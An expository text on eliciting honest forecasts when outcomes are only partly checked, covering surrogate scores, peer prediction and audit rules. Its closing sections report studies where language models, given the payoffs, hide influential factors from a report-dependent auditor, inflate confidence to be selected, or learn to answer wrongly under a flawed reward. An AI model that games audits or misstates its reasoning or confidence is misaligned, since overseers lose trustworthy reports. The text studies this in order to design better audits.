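The buyer can also calculate a range for the inspector's average loss without random assignment or any assumption about why he opened some shipments. In the original example, the opened shipments have a total loss of 53. The 450 sealed shipments in the 0.5 group each have a loss of 0.25 whether or not they are faulty, which adds 112.5. The 50 sealed shipments in the 0.9 group each have a loss of 0.01 if faulty and 0.81 if sound, so they add between 0.5 and 40.5. The average loss over all 1,000 shipments must therefore be between 0.166 and 0.206. The simple average of 0.106 is below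 this range, so it cannot be correct whatever the sealed shipments contain.

These bounds are narrow because most of the sealed shipments are in the 0.5 group, where the outcome doesn't affect the loss. Her calibration in that group is much less certain. The buyer has found 25 faults there and left 450 shipments sealed, so the fault rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

Mansouri narrows such ranges by limiting how much the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases. If they can differ by at most a factor of 2, the hidden fault rate in the 0.9 group, where the observed odds are 9 to 1, must be between 82% and 95%. The average loss must then be between 0.168 and 0.173, and the fault rate in the 0.5 group between 35% and 65%.

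The limit is a judgement that the observed data cannot confirm, and the results depend heavily on it. Mansouri took loans with known repayments and hid some of the outcomes so that the odds could differ by a factor of up to 3. Ranges that assumed a limit below 2 never contained the true loss. When Mansouri ranked pairs of models assuming no difference, 16 of 120 rankings were wrong. Liu, Molinari and Velez warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) that regulators face the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but accuracy figures from observed outcomes alone may overstate how well a system performs.

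The buyer can also use bounds to decide which shipments to open next. Opening the 50 sealed shipments in the 0.9 group would determine the inspector's average loss exactly, while opening 50 more in the 0.5 group would not narrow its range. In Mansouri's loan data, revealing the 16% of hidden outcomes that mattered most removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the largest losses, compared with 16% when the same number were revealed at random.

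### Why a good estimate can be a bad payment

A buyer who can estimate the inspector's accuracy may want to pay her according to the estimate. But even a method that correctly measures the accuracy of her reports can give her a reason to change them, as it can when data are missing at random.

The buyer could fill in an estimated loss for each sealed shipment. For a report of r, he could use r(1 − r), the average loss of a calibrated forecaster. If the forecaster is honest, his estimate is right on average. But if he opens a random fifth of the shipments and pays her less the higher her estimated loss, she can gain by misreporting. If she believes the chance of a fault is 0.3, she expects an estimated loss of 0.21 from an honest report and only 0.06 from reporting zero. If he instead assumed the worst outcome for every sealed shipment, she would do best by reporting 0.5 whatever she believed,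 because that report has the lowest maximum loss.

The doubly robust estimator has the same form as the corrected payment with a default, but uses the predicted loss m instead of the default. It therefore keeps the inspector honest if the check rates are right, even if m is a poor prediction. Accurate predictions can make up for wrong check rates when measuring accuracy, but not when keeping the inspector honest. Suppose the buyer predicts a loss of r(1 − r), plans to open half of the shipments, and actually opens 40%. His estimate is still correct for an honest inspector, but an inspector who knows the 40% rate and believes 0.3 does best by reporting 0.23, which makes the buyer's predictions wrong too.

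Medical statisticians have found this gap in a weighted version of the Brier score used when patients drop out of a study. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) shows that, with the right weights, its expected value equals that of the full Brier score. But *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) and *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) warn that such scores may not be proper when dropping out depends on the patient's characteristics.

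Using a single weight for all patients can cause this problem. Suppose two clinics have the same number of patients, and each patient has a 40% chance of relapsing in month 2 and no chance of relapsing later. In month 6, clinic A loses touch with half of its patients who haven't relapsed, while clinic B loses touch with none. To score forecasts of a relapse within the year, an evaluator gives relapses a weight of 1. For each patient known to have completed the year without a relapse, she divides the loss by 0.75, the share of relapse-free patients across both clinics who stay in touch.

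A forecaster who truthfully reports 40% for everyone gets an average loss of 0.24, the same as she would get if nobody dropped out. But if she reports 50% at clinic A and 33% at clinic B, her average loss falls to 0.233. The single weight counts too few of clinic A's healthy patients and too many of clinic B's. These errors cancel when she reports 40% at both clinics, but not when she reports a different figure for each. Weighting by each clinic's own rate would make 40% the best report at both. Jonkers and colleagues derive this version of the weighted score by dividing a proper score by a number that depends on the patient but not on the forecast.

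### Averages that a forecaster can manipulate

Even with the right check rate for every shipment, the buyer can spoil the incentives by dividing by the wrong total. Full weighting divides the sum of the weighted scores by the total number of shipments. A few large weights can make this estimate erratic, so statisticians often divide by the sum of the weights instead, which keeps the average within the range of possible scores. This is the same as rescaling the weights to sum to one, so if the buyer opens only one shipment, its weight always becomes 1 and he pays an unweighted score.

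With more shipments, a report can still affect the total weight. Suppose the inspector is certain about one large shipment, which the buyer always opens, so it scores 1 under the reward form. She believes a second shipment has a 0.5 chance of a fault, and the buyer opens it with probability 0.2 + 0.6r. Her average is 1 if he doesn't open it and will probably fall if he does. Her best report for the second shipment depends on how he calculates the average.

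| How the buyer averages the scores | Best report with one certain shipment | Best report with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, divided by the number of all shipments | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weights rescaled to sum to one | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Unweighted average of opened shipments | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling becomes less harmful as the number of shipments grows, because one report then has little effect on the total weight. The unweighted average doesn't improve with more shipments, because she still wants to keep any shipment with a below-average expected score out of the calculation. If the check rate did not depend on her report, she would report 0.5 under all three methods.

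A buyer who doesn't know the check rates might estimate them from the share of shipments he opened at each reported value. The forecaster then has another way to manipulate the result. She can report 0.493 for one shipment and never use that number again, which puts the shipment in a group of its own. If he opens it, he estimates a check rate of 100% for the group and gives the score a weight of 1, however unlikely the check was. If he leaves it sealed, he has no score for that group.

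The buyer could use full weights to set the forecaster's pay and rescaled weights to get a steadier measure of her accuracy. But this preserves her incentive to be honest only if nothing else she cares about, such as next year's contract, depends on the accuracy measure.

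## Scoring against substitutes for the missing outcome

Every correction so far needs some chance of seeing each outcome, because a buyer can't divide by a revelation probability of zero. If he resells shipments unopened to customers who never write back, he will never learn what was inside. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) mentions the effects of a policy and events in the distant future as similar cases. Without the outcome, the buyer can score the inspector only against a substitute that tends to agree with it, such as a scan of the crate or a colleague's opinion.

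### A noisy label with known errors

Suppose an X-ray flags 90% of faulty shipments but also 20% of sound ones. An inspector who believes the chance of a fault is 0.3 expects a flag with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If the buyer treats a flag as a fault and pays the Brier reward, the inspector maximizes her expected payment by reporting 0.41 instead of 0.3.

Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, correct the payment, using a method from research on training machine-learning models with noisy labels. Let e₁ be the chance that the label misses a fault and e₀ the chance of a false alarm, here 0.1 and 0.2. The buyer needs a payment A for flagged shipments and a payment B for the others that average to the true score, whatever the crate contains:

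(1 − e₁)A + e₁B = S(r, 1) and e₀A + (1 − e₀)B = S(r, 0).

Solving these equations gives

A = [(1 − e₀) · S(r, 1) − e₁ · S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

B = [(1 − e₁) · S(r, 0) − e₀ · S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

With the Brier reward and the X-ray's error rates, the payments are as follows.

| Report | Paid if flagged | Paid if not flagged | Expected payment at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.22 | 0.75 |
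| 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | −0.04 | 0.43 |

The expected payments are the same as if the buyer opened every shipment. He could also pay her the ordinary score, using the X-ray result as the outcome. She would then report 0.41, which he could convert back into her belief by calculating (0.41 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.3.

The correction makes payments more variable. A and B differ by (S(r, 1) − S(r, 0))/(1 − e₁ − e₀), so if the two error rates add up to 0.9, the difference is ten times as large as under the ordinary score. If the rates add up to 1, the X-ray is as likely to flag a sound shipment as a faulty one, so no payment based on it can elicit the probability of a fault.

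The X-ray's error rates must also not depend on anything the inspector knows. Suppose half of the crates are steel, and the X-ray misses 20% of faults in steel crates and none in wooden ones. If faults are equally common in both, it misses 10% overall. But if the score uses that overall rate, an inspector who can see the crate and believes the probability of a fault is 0.3 does best by reporting 0.26 for steel and 0.34 for wood. Using separate error rates for the two materials would solve the problem.

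### Estimating the errors from reports alone

A buyer without an X-ray could use a colleague's yes-or-no verdict as the label, but he might not know how often colleagues are wrong. Liu and Chen (2018) show in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* how to estimate the error rates from how often colleagues agree. Suppose 30% of shipments are faulty, and each colleague has the same error rates as the X-ray. One colleague then calls 41% of shipments faulty, two colleagues agree that a shipment is faulty in 27.1% of cases, and three agree in 22.4%.

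Only two explanations fit these figures. In one, 30% of shipments are faulty and colleagues have error rates of 10% and 20%. In the other, 70% are faulty and colleagues are usually wrong. If the buyer knows that most shipments are sound, he can rule out the second. When colleagues report probabilities, he can turn each report into a verdict by flipping a coin weighted by the reported probability.

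Liu and colleagues tested this approach on 14 sets of human forecasts. Its scores reflected forecasters' accuracy better than those of existing methods that also used only the forecasters' reports. The method needs many similar questions, and forecasters' information must be independent given the outcome. It also assumes that each forecaster uses the same strategy on every question. Zarkoob and colleagues object that people usually make a new strategic choice for each task.

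If everyone calls every shipment faulty, the estimated error rates add up to 1, so the method detects the problem and pays nothing. But it can't detect agreement on an irrelevant detail. Suppose 40% of shipments come in dented crates, and all colleagues call exactly those shipments faulty. A single colleague then calls 40% of shipments faulty, and any two or three colleagues agree on the same 40%. The equations imply that the colleagues never make mistakes, and the inspector would do best to predict dents.

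### Unbiased proxies

A substitute can also be a probability. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, score a report r against a proxy forecast t by paying 1 − (r − t)². If the forecaster expects the proxy to have mean m and variance v, her expected payment is

1 − (r − m)² − v.

The forecaster does best by reporting the proxy's mean, m, so the rule is strictly proper exactly when m equals the true probability, whatever that probability is. The proxy itself never has to equal the true probability. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.3, a proxy that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5 has the required mean. The outcome is also an unbiased proxy, since it is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

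Witkowski and his co-authors built a proxy for the outcome by taking the average forecast, a, and pushing it towards 0 or 1 with the formula a²/(a² + (1 − a)²). They tested it on 5,728 forecasts by 426 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The resulting scores predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores based on true outcomes.

This test concerned measurement, but the proxy may not give forecasters good incentives. Suppose everyone believes 0.7. If they all report 0.7, the proxy is 0.84, so a forecaster in a large group does best by reporting 0.84. If everyone does that, the proxy becomes 0.97, and further rounds of the same reasoning push reports towards 1. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that such a proxy will be slightly biased in practice, but think forecasters are unlikely to know the bias. They also warn that strategies other than honest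 reporting can be stable when the proxy comes from the forecasters themselves.

### Scoring people against each other

A colleague's forecast can be a biased proxy for the outcome even when the colleague is honest and competent. Suppose two inspectors independently look for a warning sign, which appears to each of them in 90% of faulty shipments and 20% of sound ones. If 30% of shipments are faulty, an inspector who sees the sign should put the probability of a fault at 0.66, and one who doesn't should put it at 0.05. But she expects her colleague's honest forecast to average 0.45 if she saw the sign and 0.19 if she didn't, because he may have seen something different. If the buyer scores her against his forecast, she does best by reporting those averages, which are closer to the 30% everyone knew beforehand than her own beliefs are.

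*Peer prediction* methods give people a reason to report honestly when the only check is other people's reports. In a version that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the buyer asks the inspector only whether she saw the sign. He converts her answer into a forecast of her colleague's answer, then scores that forecast against what the colleague says. The forecast chance that the colleague says yes is 66% if she answers yes and 24% if she answers no. If the colleague is honest, a false answer lowers her expected Brier reward by about 0.18. The buyer has to know how the two inspectors' signs are related, and both inspectors must share that understanding.

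The inspectors can earn more by not looking. If both are honest, each expects 0.80. If both always say "no", each gets 0.94 for certain, and neither gains by changing her answer alone. Later methods reduce this incentive by comparing reports across several tasks. They reward agreement on one shipment but subtract the agreement expected between unrelated shipments, so people who always give the same answer earn nothing.

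*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this doesn't fully solve the problem. People can coordinate on something easy to observe, such as the number of spelling mistakes in an essay. A method designed without knowing how the signals are distributed can't distinguish the easy signal from the one it is meant to elicit. For any such method, in some situations everyone is better off agreeing on the easy signal than doing the work needed to observe the intended one.

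In an example from *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018), essay graders judge quality correctly 70% of the time, writing style 90% of the time, and length every time. Two graders then agree on quality 58% of the time, on style 82% of the time, and on length always. Scoring on agreement can also lead an expert who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa to say Florida, because she expects others to say it. Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking experts both for their own answer and for the answers that less informed people would give. Their methods pay more for the harder information, but they assume that experts can predict superficial judgements.

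Gao and colleagues report that people answered honestly in several peer prediction experiments but coordinated on uninformative answers in another.

### Markets settled by a later report

The inspector's reports moved towards 30% because her colleague didn't have her information. If he reads her honest report before he forecasts, she expects his forecast to equal her belief on average, but she can also mislead him. Suppose she sees the sign and the buyer pays her the Brier reward for matching her colleague's forecast. If she honestly reports 0.66, she expects a reward of 0.89, because his own observation may move his forecast far from hers. If she reports 0.05, he concludes that she saw no sign, his forecast stays low, and she expects a reward of 0.99.

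Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this influence by placing many other people between the forecaster and the person who scores her. Traders in their *self-resolving market* revise a shared forecast one at a time. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability. If the final forecast is f, a trader who changed the forecast from s to r receives

f · ln(r/s) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − s)).

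This is the expected improvement in the log score if f is the true probability. The last k traders get a flat fee instead, because they are too close to the final trader.

Their theorem gives a number of later traders that is enough to limit a trader's influence. With the warning signs above, 16 later traders guarantee that her expectation of the final forecast stays within 0.01 of her belief, even if she lies. If the sign appeared in 60% of faulty shipments and 40% of sound ones, the same guarantee would require 149. With enough later traders, honesty is strictly best if everyone else is honest. Each trader has a limited number of possible signals, so even the smallest believable lie lowers her expected score by a definite amount.

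The proof assumes that traders are rational and have the same prior beliefs, and that their private signals are independent given the outcome. Each signal must also carry a minimum amount of information. If traders instead relied on the same outdated report about a supplier, adding more traders would not make the final forecast more accurate.

Uninformative agreement is still stable, but if everyone repeats the same forecast, every trader after the first earns zero. The danger is greater if the market scores each trader against someone a fixed, even number of places later, because traders can then alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1. Each trader matches the forecast she is scored against and contradicts the previous trader, which earns her an unlimited payment. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast avoids this.

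*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) questions settling an ordinary prediction market at its final price, since the contracts would have no fundamental value. It describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organizers settled at its final price because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid according to real outcomes, so this is not evidence that self-resolving markets work. Srinivasan and his co-authors had not tested their own design and called such tests the most important next step.

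### When a report moves its own label

Scoring against a substitute removes the need to see the outcome but brings back the independence problem, because the inspector's report must not influence the label that the buyer uses to score her. Della Penna rules out this influence with a condition called action-neutrality, and also calculates how much harm a small amount of it can do. The paper is mainly about language models that read people's advice and then help grade it.

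The calculation compares the actual label with a *reference label*, which the adviser's report can't affect once the decision is fixed. The *leakage* ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two labels give to any event. For a yes-or-no label, it is the difference in the probability of "yes". The payment's *sensitivity* L is the most that the payment for a fixed report can vary with the label, which is 1 for the Brier score. The *truthful margin* is the expected payment for the truth minus the expected payment for a particular lie. Della Penna proves that

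actual margin ≥ reference margin − 2Lε.

Changing the label's distribution by ε changes an expected payment by at most Lε. Leakage can lower the expected payment for the truth and raise the expected payment for the lie by up to Lε each, which gives the factor of 2.

For example, suppose the reference label is a fair coin toss and the buyer pays the loss form of the Brier score. An honest report of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. Now suppose that reporting 0.5 + ε raises the label's probability of "faulty" to 0.5 + ε. The expected loss becomes

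(0.5 + ε)(0.5 − ε) = 0.25 − ε²,

so the inspector gains ε². If ε is 0.1, she gains 0.01.

The gain is this small only because her belief is 0.5, where an honest report has the same loss whichever label appears. If she believes 0.3 and can lower the label's probability to 0.2 by reporting 0.2, her expected loss falls by 0.05, from 0.21 to 0.16, which is five times the gain from a shift of the same size at 0.5.

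Leakage also includes errors that her report doesn't cause. Suppose the buyer pays 1 if her verdict of "faulty" or "sound" matches the label, and the reference label is equally likely to be either. If the actual label is "faulty" 60% of the time whatever she reports, her expected payment is 0.6 for reporting "faulty" and 0.4 for reporting "sound". The difference of 0.2 equals 2Lε, so the bound can't be tightened in general. If ε counts only the shift that her report can cause, truthful margins fall by at most Lε.

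For probability forecasts under the Brier score, the theorem rules out a gain only from lies larger than √(2Lε), which is about 0.14 when L = 1 and ε = 0.01. A lie of size d has a reference margin of only d², so leakage can let a small lie improve the forecaster's expected score.

The result requires bounded payments. The Brier score and a log score with capped losses qualify, but the ordinary log score doesn't. Surrogate scores are more sensitive than the scores they replace. With the X-ray's error rates, L rises from 1 to 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so the same leakage can do more damage. The theorem also assumes that the reference label already makes honesty worthwhile and that the other advisers are honest. It doesn't cover collusion or one person controlling several accounts.

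Higher pay can't compensate for too much leakage. Suppose honesty beats some large lie by a reference margin of 0.05, and the adviser would gain 0.1 outside the scheme by telling that lie. If 2Lε is 0.02, multiplying the payments by 4 leaves a margin of 4 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.12, which is enough to keep her honest. If 2Lε is 0.06, no multiplier guarantees honesty, because the possible gain from manipulation grows with the payments.

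One way to prevent leakage is to build each person's label only from other people's reports. Suppose 21 people each see a sign that is right 70% of the time. If their pay depends only on the group's majority verdict and the truth, one person's answer matters only when the other 20 split evenly. This happens about 3% of the time, so her margin is at most about 3% of the payment range. Paying her instead for matching the majority of the other 20 gives a margin of 37% if they are honest, and her report can't affect that majority.

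### Substitutes, audits or both

If the buyer can open a few shipments, random audits with a fixed payment for the rest require no assumptions about colleagues' information or a label's error rates. But they give the inspector less reason to work: in the earlier example, opening a random fifth of shipments cut her gain from reading the paperwork from 0.04 to 0.008. If she needs a gain of at least 0.01 to make reading worthwhile, she won't do it under the audits. Surrogate scoring with a well-calibrated X-ray would bring her gain back to 0.04.

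The buyer could also score audited shipments against the truth and the rest against a substitute. Della Penna shows that auditing a share a of cases reduces leakage to (1 − a)ε, if the report can't affect the chance of an audit. But this mixture can be worse for honesty than audits alone. In the coin-toss example with ε = 0.1, the inspector reports 0.6 without audits. If the buyer audits a fifth of shipments and uses the leaky label for the rest, she reports 0.58. If he instead pays a fixed amount for the rest, she reports 0.5.

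He would have to audit 55% of shipments to guarantee that no lie of 0.3 or more is profitable in this mixture, because the Brier margin for such a lie is at least 0.09 and 2Lε is 0.2. Ruling out lies of 0.2 or more would require auditing 80%.

Gao and colleagues found a similar disadvantage when the substitute is other people's reports. With a fixed payment for unchecked work, the buyer only has to make effort worthwhile for one person at a time. In the paperwork example, he has to check at least 25% of shipments, since 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. With peer prediction, an inspector who works while everyone else relies on an easily obtained signal also loses the reward for agreeing with them. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, adding peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of checks needed to make honest work the best outcome for everyone. These conditions held for every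 peer-prediction method they examined that works without knowing the signals' distribution.

This argument doesn't apply to an X-ray, because it can't coordinate with the inspector. The buyer could open a random sample to measure the X-ray's error rates, then use surrogate scores for the remaining shipments. Checks can also make people more reliable substitutes. In a system that de Alfaro and colleagues proposed in 2015, teaching assistants check a few students, who serve as references for the next group, and so on. If the checks on the first group are strong enough, honesty is the only equilibrium, but students have to know which group they are in.

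If no case can be checked, the buyer can't measure a substitute's errors directly. He can estimate them from agreement between reports, but this requires the reports to be independent given the truth. If people share the same mistake, they will look accurate.

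## Experiments with language models under partial audits

Two studies from October 2026 put language models in the inspector's position. The models report numbers, a verifier checks only some of them, and a Brier-type score determines the reward. In one study, the reports influence what the verifier checks. In the other, the checks are random, but the model gets a separate benefit from reporting a high number.

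### Asking models which factors mattered

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* asks models to explain their own answers. Each question consists of several factors. In a hiring question, for example, a manager chooses between two candidates, and the factors are the candidates' identity, their behaviour, their qualifications, the job's requirements and the question's wording. The model answers, then rates from 0 to 1 how much each factor mattered. The correct rating, or *influence*, is the probability that replacing the factor changes the answer.

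To check a factor, the verifier replaces it three times and records D, the share of replacements that change the answer. A rating of r then scores −(r − D)², while an unchecked factor scores zero. If the influence is Δ, the expected loss from a check is

(r − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/3.

A truthful rating makes the first term zero. The second term is noise from using only three replacements, and even a truthful model is penalized by this amount unless Δ is exactly 0 or 1. The score uses the loss form with a default of zero, so a check can never raise it.

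The verifier can check only a few factors per question. Under *proportional* auditing, a factor's chance of being checked is proportional to its rating, and if every rating is zero, the verifier checks nothing. Under *report-independent* auditing, each factor has a fixed chance of being checked. A *mixed* rule reserves a share of the checks, called the floor, for report-independent auditing and distributes the rest in proportion to the ratings.

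The study measured influences for five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. A simulated optimiser then calculated the best ratings under each rule, treating these influences as known.

| Audit rule | Factors hidden (rated zero) | Factors inflated | Factors rated truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 36.9% | 0% | 63.1% |
| Proportional, with a bonus for each checked factor the model claims mattered | 0.4% | 63.1% | 36.5% |
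| Report-independent | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A mixed rule with a 10% floor produced about 98% truthful ratings. The log score gave the same results as the Brier-type score on a smaller sample, and a third proper rule, the spherical score, gave similar ones.

Under proportional auditing, 63.1% of ratings were truthful, but these were probably ratings of factors that had no influence, whose true rating is zero. The bonus gives the optimiser a reason to overstate such factors, and with the bonus it inflated exactly 63.1% of factors. If these are the same factors, then under proportional auditing the optimiser hid nearly every factor that mattered.

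But hiding a factor is strictly better than rating it truthfully only if its influence lies between 0 and 1. In the hiring example, the influences are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so there is no noise. Truthful ratings lose nothing however often the verifier checks them, and hiding everything also loses nothing. The two strategies therefore tie, although the paper states that a rational agent would hide everything.

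Such ties may account for much of the 36.9%. With the bonus, the best rating for a factor with an influence of one-third would be higher than one-third. But the optimiser rated nearly all the influential factors truthfully, which suggests that most had an influence of exactly 1. Under proportional auditing, it could then have hidden them simply because of how it broke ties. A tie still gives a model no reason to be honest, but rewarding it for hiding factors would be worse. A floor of any size would break the tie in favour of honesty. With a 10% floor and one check per question, hiding everything in the hiring example has an expected loss of 0.04, while truthful ratings still have an expected loss of zero.

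### What a floor does not repair

The paper proves that truthful ratings beat hiding everything once the floor exceeds a threshold that depends on the influences and the noise. According to the paper, this theorem doesn't rule out hiding only some factors.

Suppose five factors have influences of 1, 1/3, 0, 0 and 0, and the verifier makes one check per question on average. The second factor's noise is (1/3)(2/3)/3, or about 0.074. The table shows the expected loss for three sets of ratings, all truthful about the last three factors.

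| Ratings of the first two factors | No floor | 10% floor | 50% floor | All checks report-independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Both hidden | 0 | 0.024 | 0.119 | 0.237 |
| Only the second hidden | 0 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.037 |

The theorem's threshold here is 1/13, or about 8%. With a 10% floor, telling the truth is better than hiding both factors, as the theorem predicts, but hiding only the second factor is better still. The floor must exceed 45% of the budget before telling the truth is better than hiding only the second factor.

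Even with a 50% floor, truthful ratings are not quite optimal, because half of the checks still follow the ratings. A model that rates the other factors truthfully does best by rating the second factor at about 0.28 instead of its true value of 0.33. It can also gain by rating an irrelevant factor as slightly important, which draws checks away from the noisy factor. These incentives disappear only when none of the checks depend on the ratings.

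In the paper's simulations, truthful forecasts scored better than every partial distortion tested when the floor was 10% or more. We would expect this if most influences were 0 or 1, but the example above shows that the result doesn't hold in general.

The verifier could make truthful ratings exactly optimal by combining the floor with inverse-probability weighting, but rarely checked factors would then have large weights. In the example with a 10% floor, a factor rated zero has a 2% chance of being checked, so its weight would be 50.

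### Real models with and without a payoff table

The study then gave the five real models a menu of possible ratings, including truthful ones, all zeros and all high. The models followed the incentives closely only when the menu showed each option's expected reward. With that information, they mostly chose to hide everything under proportional auditing and to be truthful under report-independent auditing.

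This is weak evidence of strategic behaviour. The prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so they only had to find the largest number in a list. When given only a description of the rule, they had to work out the best option themselves, although the description of proportional auditing did say that factors rated zero were "essentially never audited".

Feedback can partly replace the payoff table. In a repeated version of the experiment, the models saw their scores and the measured influences after each round. Proportional auditing led to more hiding, and the difference was clearer for the two strongest models over 20 rounds. The paper describes these results as evidence of the effect's direction, not proof that the models reached their best strategies.

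A better audit rule can't help if a model is unable to identify what influenced its answer. When the prompt asked for ratings, with no reward to maximize, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.965 for maths problems, 0.709 for questions about social bias and 0.458 for yes-or-no questions about common knowledge. Rating every factor 0.5 would score at least 0.75, so the models did worse than this uninformative strategy on the last two benchmarks. In one case, a model answered that John, not Helen, was good at maths. Swapping their genders changed its answer, although it had rated the importance of gender as zero. Random checks would expose such an error whether or not it was deliberate.

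### When confidence wins selection

In the other study, Zhou and colleagues consider a platform where six language-model agents search for documents and state their confidence in what they found. The platform uses the work of the two agents that state the highest confidence. Its random audits meet the three conditions for truthful reporting, but being selected is worth 1 unit to an agent whether or not its work is good.

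The researchers fixed each agent's work and initial confidence, then asked for a final confidence under different descriptions of the pay.

| Pay described to the agent | Average change in confidence, relative to neutral | Share of agents below the cut-off that moved above it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection, plus a Brier reward | +0.070 | 51.6% |

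Asking again also added noise. Even under the neutral description, the mean absolute difference between the reports and the initial confidence was 0.185.

The Brier reward reduced the exaggeration, but it should not have deterred an agent that maximized its expected payoff, because the expected penalty for exaggerating cannot exceed the 1 unit gained from selection. Even so, about half of the agents below the cut-off stayed below it. When Zhou and colleagues gave agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report, the share crossing the cut-off rose to 75.3%. As in the factor study, models responded more strongly to the incentives when given the payoffs.

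Checking more work would not remove the benefit from selection, because inverse-probability weighting already gives agents the same expected Brier reward as a full audit. In the factor study, however, the distortion comes from selective checking, so checking every factor would remove it.

Good calibration doesn't protect against this incentive either. The DeepSeek agents had the most accurate initial confidences, with an average Brier loss of 0.138, compared with more than 0.5 for the Qwen agents. But in a simulation where every agent maximized its payoff under the Brier reward, the DeepSeek agents' reports moved furthest from their initial confidences, by an average of 0.668, while the others moved by about 0.2. This doesn't mean that DeepSeek models are more inclined to cheat, because how far reports move also depends on how far an agent's confidence is from the cut-off.

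### Removing the benefit from selection

Zhou and colleagues tested two remedies. The first is Boutilier's compensation rule, which deducts the benefit an agent gets from being selected, leaving only the Brier reward. The second also rewards a selected agent if its work proves relevant and penalizes it for displacing other agents.

Suppose only one place is available, and relevant work earns a credit of 1. An agent believes its work has a 0.5 chance of being relevant, and its rival reports 0.6. To take the place, the agent must report just over 0.6. With compensation alone, this lowers its expected payoff by about 0.1² = 0.01. Under the second scheme, the agent also expects a credit of 0.5 but is charged 0.6, so its total expected loss is about 0.11.

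| Scheme, with the payoff tool | Average gap between report and initial confidence | Share crossing the cut-off | Queries with the same selection as under the initial confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from selection, plus a Brier reward | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensation and a Brier reward | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Compensation, Brier reward, credit and charge | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

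Both remedies nearly removed the distortion, but the agents had the tool, which calculated payoffs from their initial confidence. Under either remedy, an agent only had to choose the report with the highest payoff to repeat that confidence. Zhou and colleagues did not test the remedies on agents without the tool, so we don't know whether describing the compensation to an agent would be enough.

The credit and charge help more when agents estimate their payoffs badly. In simulations with noise added to the estimates, 11.2% of reports changed the selection when the credit and charge were used, compared with 18.6% without them.

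The credit and charge also make the scheme less sensitive to errors in the platform's estimate of the benefit from selection. If the platform underestimates this benefit by 5%, agents still gain 0.05 from being selected. With compensation alone, an agent then gains from raising its report by up to √0.05, or about 0.22, if that gets it selected. In simulations with errors of this size, the platform made exactly the right selection for about 15% of queries with compensation alone and 46.5% with the credit and charge, compared with 100% when it knew the benefit exactly.

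When the platform audited only 10% of the agents' work, the variance of their payments was 15.4 times as high as under a full audit. In a second task, where agents diagnosed database faults, it was 30.1 times as high. The platform audited none of the six agents in just over half of the rounds, consistent with the expected rate of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

The variance increased more than tenfold partly because the scored part of the payment was zero without an audit. A default payment close to the expected score would probably bring the increase closer to tenfold. Zhou and colleagues held the reports fixed when they calculated these variances, so the results don't show whether agents would report differently when their payments fluctuate this much.

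### Training models to state their confidence

In both studies, the models learned about the payoffs from prompts. Developers can also build a scoring rule into training through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this approach to train a small language model to answer questions and state its confidence. If r is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

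y − (r − y)².

If a model estimates that its answer has probability p of being correct and reports p, its expected score is p − p(1 − p) = p². Because this rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence truthfully. The model's choice of answer determines which event is scored, so the reward for correctness plays the same role as the bonus for on-time delivery when the inspector could steer the order to either supplier.

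If the reward were only the Brier term, a model that truthfully reported its probability p of being correct would have an expected reward of −p(1 − p). This is zero, the maximum, when the answer is certain to be wrong, so the model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that training a small model with only a Brier or log score reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

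They also combined the correctness reward with a Brier term of double weight. A truthful answer then has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by deliberately answering such questions wrongly. On questions with some sources removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% for easy questions and from 21% to 10% for hard ones. The same reward severely reduced accuracy on one maths dataset but hardly changed it on another, so a flawed incentive doesn't always have a visible effect in training.

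Given these results, the models in the October experiments that adapted little to a description of an audit rule might still learn to exploit the rule if developers trained them on its rewards. Neither October study tested this.

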